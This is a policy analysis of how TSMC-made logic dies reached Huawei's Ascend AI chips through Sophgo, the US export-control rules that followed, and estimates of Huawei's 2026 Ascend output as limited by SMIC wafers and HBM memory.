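Ahmad and Wagner's measurements show that SMIC's N+2 differs from TSMC's N6, a close relative of TSMC's 7 nm process, in both gate pitch and M1 pitch. Gate pitch alone can mislead, because SMIC's newer N+3 has the same gate pitch as N6. However, N+3's M1 wires are much closer together. Comparing dozens of such dimensions makes it unlikely that an analyst would mistake one foundry's chip for another's.

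A designer would find it hard to disguise these dimensions. Each foundry has its own rules for how close together features can be, and engineers have to redo much of a chip's physical design to move it to another foundry.

TechInsights sells its detailed analyses to subscribers, so outsiders cannot check its measurements of the 910B. TSMC's reaction is good corroboration, because a foundry has the layout files for every die it makes and can compare them with a photograph of a suspect die to identify the customer. TechInsights' measurements alone suggest that TSMC made the dies, but they do not show who paid for the wafers or where the dies went afterwards.

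### What nobody has established publicly

The largest gap is the route from Sophgo to Huawei. Reuters could not determine how the die ended up in Huawei's product. TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) relayed a claim from unnamed industry sources that Huawei uses firms like Sophgo to order chips on its behalf. The claim is general and provides no evidence about these dies. Sophgo might have sold them directly to Huawei or through other companies. It is also unclear who paid for the order and who packaged the dies with memory.

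Accounts differ on what kind of company Sophgo was. In a letter to the US Commerce Department, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) called it both Huawei's "front company" and a Chinese design firm. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), refers to Huawei "shell companies" in the plural. A shell company normally has little business of its own, but Sophgo was a long-standing TSMC customer with research centres in several cities. Either Sophgo was a working company that lent its name to the order, or the CSIS account includes other firms that nobody has named.

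Another open question is how much TSMC knew or should have noticed. Tom's Hardware argued in 2024 that Huawei could not possibly slip such a complex design past TSMC under another firm's name. heise online similarly argued that no company can order a chip from TSMC without TSMC realising what it is making. TSMC did make the die, which refutes the stronger version of this argument, but it is still fair to question TSMC's checks.

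A foundry can see a chip's design in detail, and TSMC had made the original Ascend 910 only a few years earlier, so it could probably tell that Sophgo's die was a large AI processor. It would have been harder to tell that the die was meant for Huawei, because the 910B's layout differed from the earlier chip's. TSMC said in its annual report that its place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about the final users of its chips.

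Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made an AI chip of this kind for any company headquartered in China, given the risk that it would reach a restricted firm (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). On this view, the type of chip and the buyer's location were enough reason to refuse the order, even if TSMC could not identify the final customer.

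### How many dies did Huawei get?

Published estimates range from just over 2 million to nearly 3 million logic dies. No invoice or shipping record is public, so each estimate depends on sources or calculations that outsiders cannot fully check.

CSIS gives the lowest figure. Government officials told its researchers that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. This is a minimum, so it is compatible with the higher estimates. CSIS calculated that 2 million dies would be enough for 1 million 910Cs, but its industry sources said that only about 75% of 910Cs worked after packaging, which would leave about 750,000 working chips.

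Heim estimated that TSMC made nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's order and "likely ended up with Huawei". The figure is for chips TSMC made, and their delivery to Huawei is inferred. Reuters did not explain how Heim arrived at the number.

The most detailed estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate a total of 2.9 million dies and say that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo. They divide all the dies between 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two dies each, with no allowance for packaging losses. At CSIS's survival rate of 75%, the dies assigned to the 910C would yield fewer than 800,000 working chips.

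The two SemiAnalysis figures are at least consistent with each other. If a wafer cost $10,000, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, and 2.9 million dies would mean 58 per wafer. About 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer, so the implied yield is roughly 73%. That is plausible for a mature TSMC process, especially if Huawei could use dies with minor defects by switching off the faulty parts. But at $14,000 a wafer, almost every die would have to work.

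The $500 million figure may not be independent evidence. A week before SemiAnalysis published it, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more under rules that allow fines of up to twice the value of the illegal sales. A maximum fine of $1 billion would correspond to $500 million in sales. SemiAnalysis may have had its own data on the wafers, or it may have worked backwards from the possible fine.

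Letters from politicians add little support for these figures because they repeat earlier estimates. The House committee chairman's letter of August 2026 gives the $500 million figure and cites SemiAnalysis for it. An earlier letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) refers to nearly 3 million chips, the number Heim had already given. Huawei seems to have received at least 2 million dies, and quite possibly close to 3 million. The difference could be enough for several hundred thousand 910Cs.

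### The 910C contained the same dies

In August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C, and this time it made its findings public. It found logic dies from TSMC in multiple samples, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). It also found HBM2E, an older generation of HBM, made by Samsung in one sample and by SK Hynix in another.

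TSMC told Bloomberg that the dies appeared to be the type TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer design or a more recently made die. SK Hynix said it had stopped all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, and Samsung said it had no business with companies on the restricted list. Bloomberg could not establish when or how Huawei had obtained the memory, some of which it may have stockpiled before the United States restricted HBM sales to China in late 2024.

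A chip that Huawei began shipping in volume in 2025 could therefore contain dies that TSMC stopped making in 2024, so the teardown is not evidence of a new leak at TSMC.

It also does not show that every 910C had TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained samples of the 910B and 910C and found TSMC dies in every one. They did not say how many samples. Finding TSMC dies in ten randomly chosen chips would not rule out SMIC having supplied about a quarter of the total, because even then all ten would have TSMC dies about one time in twenty. Real samples are also not random, because laboratories take what they can buy and several chips may come from the same batch.

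### Claims about other Huawei parts

SemiAnalysis believes that Huawei obtained other parts from TSMC besides the Ascend dies. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei was also using shell companies to have TSMC make the switches that carry data between the Ascend chips in its CloudMatrix system. They made a similar claim about the Kunpeng 930, a general-purpose data-centre processor, which they said TSMC made on its more advanced 5 nm process.

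The evidence for these claims is weaker than for the 910B. SemiAnalysis says it believes them but names no intermediary. In its April article, it also mentioned a rumour that Huawei was still receiving TSMC wafers through another firm, which it said it could not verify. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, but it said the same when its dies were found in the 910B, so its denial is weak evidence against the claims.

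If SemiAnalysis is right, searching only for AI processors would miss part of the help that Huawei gets from abroad. Huawei's large systems also need many switches, and every switch or processor that TSMC makes leaves SMIC with more capacity for Ascend dies.

### How long the diversion went unnoticed

The date when TSMC began making the dies is not public. The House committee chairman's letter places the diversion in 2023 and 2024. Production continued for about 21 months before TSMC stopped shipments if it started at the beginning of 2023, and for less time if it started later that year.

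The 910B was already in servers in 2022, before the period given in the letter. Either the letter's dates are too late or the earliest 910Bs used dies from another source, presumably SMIC. If SMIC did make those dies, a laboratory that opened an early 910B would have correctly credited SMIC, but that finding would not have shown who made the dies in later chips.

Most of the dies had left TSMC before the public heard about them. If TSMC delivered the 2.9 million dies estimated by SemiAnalysis evenly over 21 months, it shipped about 140,000 a month, enough for 70,000 910Cs before packaging losses. At that rate, a teardown six months earlier would have kept more than 800,000 dies from reaching Huawei.

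## What rules changed after the discovery?

After the 910B case, the United States stopped letting foundries rely on a customer's description of what a chip can do. A rule issued in January 2025 would have stopped the Sophgo order, even if TSMC knew nothing about Huawei, because a Chinese company was ordering a very large die on an advanced process. A stricter rule from November 2026 has also delayed some ordinary chips for phones and cars.

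### What TSMC had to check before the case

When a Chinese company ordered chips, TSMC had to consider whether the chips would end up with a firm on the Entity List, such as Huawei, and whether they exceeded the performance limits the United States had set in October 2022. Sophgo was not on the list at the time. TSMC relied heavily on what customers disclosed about a chip's final user and its performance.

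In October 2023, the US Commerce Department introduced Red Flag 19, a warning sign for foundries to look for. According to a later foundry rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry had to treat a product as likely to need an export licence if it would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whatever the customer said about its performance. The foundry then had to investigate and, if doubts remained, was supposed to ask the bureau for advice or apply for a licence.

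Sophgo's die was probably large enough to meet the first half of that test. At the density of TSMC's N6 process, a 665 mm² die would hold about 70 billion transistors, and TSMC's 7 nm process is only somewhat less dense. A foundry could more easily miss the second half, because a packager adds the HBM later and may work for the customer. The die's layout includes connections for HBM, but a foundry has to look for them.

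The bureau has since acknowledged several weaknesses in the test. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors still exceed the performance limits. A customer can order a die just under the threshold and have another company combine it with other dies in one package. Contracts can prevent a foundry from analysing a customer's confidential design files, and the finished chip's speed is hard to work out even with the files. The bureau did not say which of these weaknesses, if any, explained the Sophgo order. If production began early in 2023, the first dies left TSMC before Red Flag 19 existed.

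Red Flag 19 was based on what a chip could do, not on who had designed it, so Sophgo's name on the order would not have triggered it.

### The first response: a letter and a listing

In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced chips to Chinese customers. According to Reuters, the order came in a letter and covered chips for AI accelerators and graphics processors made on 7 nm or more advanced processes. Such a letter lets the department act without first writing a public rule, but it binds only the company that receives it. Samsung, which also makes advanced chips for other firms, would have needed a separate letter.

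If TSMC had received that letter two years earlier and recognised the die as an AI processor, it should have refused Sophgo's order. TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo by the time the letter arrived.

The US Commerce Department added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, along with 15 other entities. Of the 16, 14 were in China and two in Singapore. The listing prevents Sophgo from placing the same order again, but it would not have stopped the original one, because the US government had no public case against Sophgo until the dies were found in Huawei's chips. Huawei could also look for an unlisted intermediary.

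A company's listing may not cover its affiliates. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that extended controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, but it suspended the rule that November. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. Until then, officials generally have to find and list each affiliate by name.

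### The January 2025 rule

The January 2025 foundry rule reversed the burden of proof. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes it as an answer to Chinese "backdoor access" through foundries and cites the TSMC diversion as an example. Since 31 January 2025, foundries and packagers have had to presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below is a controlled AI chip for data centres. They need a licence to export it unless they can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

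1. **The designer is trusted.** The rule named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. It also let "authorised" designers qualify if they had their headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, had no Chinese parent company and agreed to give the foundry information about themselves and their chips.
2. **The foundry packages the chip.** It must do this outside China and attest that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
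3. **An approved packager does so.** The packager must make the same attestation. The rule named 24 approved companies.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The count covers all the dies in a package, so splitting a large processor into several dies in the same package does not lower it. To estimate the count, a company multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit per square millimetre. The bureau chose these measures because they are easier to verify than performance. A foundry knows which process it is using and can confirm the number of transistors with the packager.

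Sophgo's order would have failed all three tests. Sophgo could not have qualified as an approved or authorised designer because it is headquartered in China. Under the rule's method, a 665 mm² die would exceed the limit of 30 billion transistors if made on any process denser than about 45 million transistors per square millimetre, and TSMC's 7 nm process is far denser. TSMC would have had to apply for a licence, and the US government would have been very unlikely to approve millions of AI dies for a Chinese company.

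A front company in Taiwan or another trusted country would have had a better chance, because it could have hidden its Chinese owner and tried to qualify as an authorised designer. The rule includes a questionnaire about the customer to prevent this. The foundry has to check, for example, whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. The foundry might detect a new shell company this way, but it would be less likely to detect an established company like Sophgo.

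Foundries must also send the bureau quarterly reports on authorised designers, listing product names and how many covered chips were sold. These reports would help with supply-chain tracking, but they leave out sales to approved designers such as Nvidia, whose chips account for much of the world's AI computing power.

The authorised route was meant to be temporary. After 13 April 2026, a designer would also have had to apply for approved status, and its authorisation would have expired 180 days after it applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later moved the April date to 31 December 2026.

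### Penalties in the United States and Taiwan

The Commerce Department also investigated TSMC's work for Sophgo. Reuters reported that TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more, but as of early December 2026, neither the department nor TSMC appears to have announced a fine or a settlement.

A fine could change how TSMC treats doubtful orders, although it cannot recover the dies. A foundry that could lose twice the value of a sale has good reason to turn away customers it cannot vet.

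In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own export-control list of companies that Taiwanese firms need permission to supply. Like the US Entity List, this would not have stopped an order placed in Sophgo's name. The government also plans to make unauthorised exports a crime. This could deter people in Taiwan who knowingly help a front company, but prosecutors would probably have to show what those people knew.

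### A gap in the rule

The January 2025 rule relied partly on a worldwide licence requirement in a separate measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued the same week. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. This left it unclear whether foundries still had to carry out the new checks for customers outside China.

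John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, raised the problem in a letter to the bureau in August 2026. He warned that foundries might be free to send unpackaged advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks, the kind of export he blamed for the Sophgo diversion. The committee said on its website that the bureau could fix this by issuing guidance confirming that the worldwide requirement still applied, or by taking broader regulatory action.

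An order shipped to Sophgo in China would still have needed a licence during this period. If Sophgo had asked TSMC to deliver the dies to a designer in another country, the need for a licence would have been less certain.

### The November 2026 rule

A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came into force three months later, on 19 November 2026. Much of it concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres, but it also narrows the ways to overcome the presumption about advanced dies.

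*TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes the change as stopping foundries from relying on customers' specifications. The January 2025 rule already barred foundries from relying on a customer's word alone. Under the new rule, they can no longer rely on their own checks for many designers either.

이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that a transistor count from the foundry or an approved packager no longer overcomes the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent company is based in China, Russia or another country of concern. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers to have a higher risk of diversion. These designers now need approved or authorised status, or the foundry needs a licence. According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese companies from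 setting up fronts in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips with transistor counts just below the limit.

A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7 nm process until the new rule took effect (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Reuters could not verify how those orders were arranged. The earlier rule left room for them, since at N6 density a package could hold about 280 mm² of logic and stay below 30 billion transistors. That is less than half the size of the 910B's die, but a buyer could make up some of the difference by ordering more chips.

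The original Sophgo order would have had the same result under both rules, because the die was already too large in January 2025. The new rule would have made more difference if Sophgo had ordered smaller dies or used a subsidiary in Singapore.

It may do less about front companies elsewhere. The bureau formally withdrew the worldwide licence requirement that Moolenaar's committee wanted confirmed, and replaced it with requirements for particular countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limits on overcoming the presumption depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. Companies with Chinese parents need a licence wherever they are, but a front company in Japan or Europe might still get its dies if nobody discovered who owned it.

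TSMC's new guidance to its staff is meant to cover this case. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC now looks more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. These checks might have delayed Sophgo's order while TSMC asked who would package the dies and where they would go. They would have exposed Huawei only if the answers had been truthful or TSMC could have checked them independently.

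### Phone, television and car chips

The Straits Times reports that TSMC has told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer gets a US licence. Chinese designers can generally still use the older 28 nm and 40 nm processes if their chips don't need HBM or advanced packaging. Samsung has also paused some shipments to Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report cited in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026).

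Many of the affected chips have little to do with AI data centres. The 16 nm and 14 nm processes are about a decade old, and Morales lists phone, television and car chips among the products at risk. A 140 mm² phone processor, the size of Huawei's Kirin 9030, would have about 15 billion transistors at N6 density, half the limit in the January 2025 rule. Under that rule, TSMC could have packaged such a chip for a Chinese phone company that was not on the Entity List, attested to its transistor count and shipped it without a licence, but it can no longer do so.

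The delays also affect companies outside China. InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), which relays a Nikkei Asia report, says TSMC is holding some orders from non-Chinese designers while it checks compliance. The United States has not banned these chips outright, so some orders may go ahead after the checks. In South Korea, 이 reports concern about lost business at Samsung's foundry and the country's packagers. Six Korean companies are on the approved packagers' list, but their approval no longer helps customers from the excluded countries.

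Designers in Singapore or Malaysia without a Chinese parent can apply for approved status. Under the January 2025 rule, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China are not eligible, because the bureau thinks they could come under pressure to give foundries false information. A Chinese maker of television chips therefore depends on licences, even if its product is harmless. The bureau is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it. In the meantime, Chinese designers that lose access to TSMC may turn to SMIC, where their phone and car chips could compete with Huawei's Ascend dies for production capacity.

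## How many AI chips can China make, and what limits the number?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The combined rated computing power of the 2026 chips is less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship that year. SMIC could probably supply logic dies for more Ascends, but Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for them.

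Huawei and SMIC don't publish production figures for Ascend, so outsiders estimate output from wafers, yields and memory purchases. Each step involves an assumption, and the errors multiply.

### From a wafer to finished chips

The logic side of the count is one line of arithmetic:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

A 300 mm wafer has about 106 times the area of the Ascend 910C's 665 mm² die, but rectangular dies leave gaps along the round edge. A common approximation for the number of dies lost is π × 300 / √(2A), where A is the die's area in square millimetres. The loss is about 26 dies for the 910C, so roughly 80 fit. About 143 of the Ascend 950's 400 mm² dies fit on the same wafer.

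The Poisson formula, Y = e^(−AD), gives the die yield Y, where A is the die area, now in square centimetres, and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. To show the effect of die size, Epoch AI supposes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² Kirin 9020 phone processor dies work. Then 0.70 = e^(−1.37 × D), so D is about 0.26. The table applies this defect density to both Ascend dies and, like Epoch AI, assumes that 80% of packages work.

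| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Die yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Pairs of working dies | 7 | 25 |
| Finished chips per wafer | 6 | 20 |

Each SMIC wafer therefore yields more than three times as many 950s as 910Cs. Part of this gain only reflects smaller chips, since each 950 has 60% as much logic silicon as a 910C. But the area of working silicon per wafer also doubles, from about 9,400 mm² to 20,000 mm². Huawei gave up some speed per chip in exchange for wasting much less silicon.

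The 950's real advantage may be smaller. SMIC makes it on N+3, a newer process with finer wiring, and new processes usually have more defects at first. At 0.4 defects per square centimetre, only 20% of the 950's dies would work and a wafer would yield 14 pairs, still twice the 910C's number in the table.

The 70% yield is only an illustration, and Huawei may be doing better. Tsai and Li reported a yield of 40% for the 910C. If that figure is for single dies, the defect density is about 0.14, and a wafer gives 16 pairs of 910C dies or 41 pairs of 950 dies. Huawei can also use some faulty dies by switching off the damaged cores, which the Poisson formula ignores.

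Packaging losses are smaller, but each failed assembly may waste two good dies and all the memory beside them. A packager can test the dies before joining them, so the die yield counts only once even though each chip needs two dies. CSIS puts the 910C's packaging yield at 75%, close to Epoch AI's 80%. People familiar with Huawei's plans, quoted in Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, said the difficulty of joining two dies partly explained the shortage of 910Cs in 2025.

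### How many wafers can Chinese fabs process?

Estimates of China's advanced chipmaking capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to reach 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of the year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this forecast conservative. Five months later, Nikkei's sources put the whole country's current output at fewer than 20,000 wafers, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

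The difference in scope makes the conflict worse, since SMIC alone should not have more capacity than all of China. Patel and colleagues may have counted what the installed machines could process, and Nikkei's sources what the fabs were producing. A fab can run well below its capacity while engineers are still setting up new lines. Capacity also depends on the product, since an N+3 wafer takes more machine time than one made on an older process. One of the estimates may also be wrong.

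Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives a range of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for 2025, rising to 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. These figures cover everything at 22 nm and below, so they include wafers that could not be used for Ascend dies. The article cites no source for them.

Figures for later years are mostly targets. Nikkei's sources said China wants to reach 100,000 wafers within one to two years, and some said Beijing wants to add another 500,000 by 2030. Tom's Hardware gives similar numbers as monthly rates but describes them as SMIC's own goals. It also gives 500,000 as the total for 2030, not an addition. Nikkei doubted that production could grow so much while US export controls restrict the supply of equipment.

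Some of the growth will come from Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group. Its foundry business, Huali, was preparing a 7 nm process at a Shanghai plant, according to Reuters' *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026). Huawei worked with Huali on the technology. Two sources said Huali planned to reach a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 and expand later.

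heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* calls this small-scale and notes that TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month across all its old and new technologies. For AI chips, though, even a small line matters. At 20 chips a wafer, 3,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 720,000 Ascend 950s a year. Huali's first yields will probably be lower than that, and Huawei will not get the whole line, since the Chinese chip designer Biren is already using it to prepare a product. Huawei-linked fabs of unclear ownership could add more capacity.

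### Are wafers the limit?

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s. Making them would take 53,000 wafers at 20 chips a wafer, or about 4,500 wafers a month. That monthly rate is less than a quarter of Nikkei's figure and a tenth of the capacity that Patel and colleagues expected at the end of 2025.

Phone processors also need these wafers. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its capacity because, with SMIC's poor yields, small phone dies made better business sense. At the same defect density, a wafer holds about 310 working phone dies of 140 mm², so 30 million phones a year would take about 8,000 wafers a month. Huawei's newest phone processor needs more wafers because it stacks two dies.

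The remaining 430,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate are 910Cs. If SMIC had to make all their dies at the yield in the table, it would need another 6,300 wafers a month. Adding the wafers for the 950s and the phones brings the total to nearly 19,000 a month, just under Nikkei's 20,000. Wafers could become scarce if capacity and yields are both at the low end, but SMIC has spare capacity if either is much higher. Huawei may also still have some of the dies that TSMC made, although Patel and colleagues expected them to run out by mid-2026.

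Patel and colleagues were confident that SMIC had enough capacity. They wrote that 20,000 wafers a month at most would produce "millions of Ascend die per month", but this cannot be right for dies of the 910C's size, because a wafer holds only 80 and 20,000 wafers therefore hold 1.6 million before any losses. Millions of dies a year would be reasonable, since 20,000 wafers a month would give 3.4 million a year at 14 working dies a wafer and 7.7 million at a 40% yield.

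New capacity takes months to produce finished chips. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into packaged Ascends, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. Any line that opened in the second half of 2026 will therefore add almost nothing to that year's output. At 4,500 wafers a month, about 36,000 wafers would be in progress at any time, enough for some 700,000 Ascend 950s.

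### The stockpile of foreign memory

An AI chip needs memory as well as logic dies, so a full estimate must also count HBM stacks. Dividing the number of working stacks by the number each chip needs gives the number of chips that the memory can support. The 910C, for example, needs eight 16 GB stacks for its 128 GB of memory. Huawei can package only as many chips as the scarcer part, logic dies or memory, allows.

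Most of Huawei's HBM has come from abroad. Chinese companies acquired about 13 million stacks before US controls took effect at the end of 2024, according to Patel and colleagues. They attribute 11.4 million of these to Samsung, including 7 million that arrived in the month between the controls' announcement and the compliance deadline. They blame the stockpiling on this one-month grace period and on the long public build-up to the rule, which gave buyers months to prepare.

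Thirteen million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs before packaging losses. Epoch AI works out how much of this Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

1. Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025, it made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. These chips contain 6.1 million stacks.
3. With a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei used up 7.6 million stacks to make them.
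4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks could support 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 would survive packaging.

The result depends heavily on the first step. If Huawei had received all 13 million stacks, it would have had enough memory left for about 540,000 working chips. The number of chips made in 2025 matters just as much, because each one leaves less memory for 2026. An error in the 2025 figure therefore tends to cause an opposite error in the 2026 figure, so the total for both years is more reliable than either figure alone.

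Huawei has probably also received smuggled HBM. Patel and colleagues allege that companies including CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. The memory would be the only valuable part of these chips. Patel and colleagues thought this trade had stopped by September 2025, after they exposed it, but warned that there could be other sources.

Epoch AI uses the two distributors' monthly revenue reports to estimate how much HBM was smuggled. It treats any unusual increase in revenue as coming from smuggling and converts the money to memory at $15 a gigabyte. On this basis, the HBM smuggled in 2025 left enough in the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative. Some of the extra revenue may have been legitimate, and if the price was higher than $15, the same money bought less memory.

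The price may well be higher. Two people told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times as much (*China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). Their account supports the idea that smuggling continues, but doesn't include quantities.

### Chinese-made memory

CXMT is China's main hope for replacing foreign HBM. It already makes ordinary memory on a large scale, with 10% of global revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to the market research firm Counterpoint, but HBM is harder to make. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* divides the problem into the memory dies, the base die that routes signals in and out of the stack, and the packaging that joins them, and CXMT faces a different bottleneck in each.

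Stacking also compounds small losses, because every layer and joint has to work. If each layer in an eight-layer stack had a 96% chance of success, 72% of stacks would work. At 85% per layer, only 27% would. Those yields are close to the ones Reuters' sources gave for HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, which were about 70% for SK Hynix and 20% to 30% for CXMT.

CXMT is going ahead anyway because Chinese AI chip designers are so short of memory. In late August 2026, Reuters' *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026) reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. By late October it had sent samples to several designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. One source said the samples performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT has missed earlier target dates. It had planned to launch HBM3 in the first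 half of 2026, but Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that it had yet to place orders for mass production.

Forecasts for CXMT are much higher. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI uses these figures but treats each as the rate reached at the end of the year, and allows five months for a memory wafer to become part of a finished chip. These two adjustments reduce its estimate of how many chips Huawei can make with domestic HBM in 2026 by a factor of four. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and all of XMC's output, which it puts at a tenth of CXMT's.

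Huawei is also trying to secure its own memory supply. It is reportedly planning a state-backed plant in Shenzhen with the memory maker SwaySure to produce DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM stacks (Li, 2026, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*). The plant was still being planned in July 2026, so it could not have supplied any of that year's chips.

The Ascend 950PR avoids the HBM shortage because it probably uses slower, phone-type memory, which CXMT could already make in large quantities in early 2026.

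### How many Ascends will Huawei make in 2026?

Epoch AI assigns each Ascend model to the memory that fits it and adds up the results. Its median estimate for 2026 has four parts and totals 880,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). The last column of the table is calculated from that total and Epoch AI's method, which counts an Ascend 950 as about half an H100.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
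|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Not HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | **880,000** |

The older 910C makes up 29% of the chips but 39% of the computing power, because it has much more logic silicon than the 950 and a higher rated speed at 16-bit precision. When the foreign stockpile runs out, Huawei will therefore lose a larger share of its computing power than of its chips.

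The 750,000 950PRs are the largest part of the estimate, and that figure comes from a reported production target. Tom's Hardware wrote that Huawei had shipped samples in January and expected full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year. If Huawei made half as many as planned, the total would fall by about 190,000 H100e.

Newer reports cast more doubt on the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM. Those chips would need about 1.2 million working HBM stacks, allowing for packaging losses. In late October, CXMT was still preparing limited production of HBM3E. A month later, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026). Without these 950DTs, Epoch AI's estimate would drop to 1.26 million Ascends, or about 760,000 H100e.

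The first cluster of 950DTs began operating in November. Downing notes that Huawei ships them with its own brand of HBM and has not named the manufacturer. The stacks could come from early production at CXMT or XMC, or Huawei could be using foreign memory dies. A teardown could settle this, as one did for the 910C. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at one site, which would take half of all those in Epoch AI's estimate.

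Huawei acknowledged in September that it couldn't meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% that month as memory became more expensive. These increases are consistent with memory limiting production, although strong demand would also raise prices.

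### Why did earlier forecasts differ?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei's output would fall from 805,000 Ascends in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is almost the same, but its figure for 2026 is five times as high as theirs.

The two forecasts are similar for chips that use domestic HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, while Epoch AI forecasts 240,000 950DTs. The totals differ partly because half of Epoch AI's is 950PRs, which need no HBM. Patel and colleagues had mentioned slower memory as an option but thought it unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use. Most of the remaining difference comes from the foreign stockpile, which Patel and colleagues expected to run out by the end of 2025 and Epoch AI thinks lasted into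 2026.

They also calculated that with unlimited memory, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs from SMIC's logic dies in 2026, instead of 300,000. This is the clearest estimate of how much the memory shortage reduces Huawei's output, though it relies on their high figures for SMIC's capacity.

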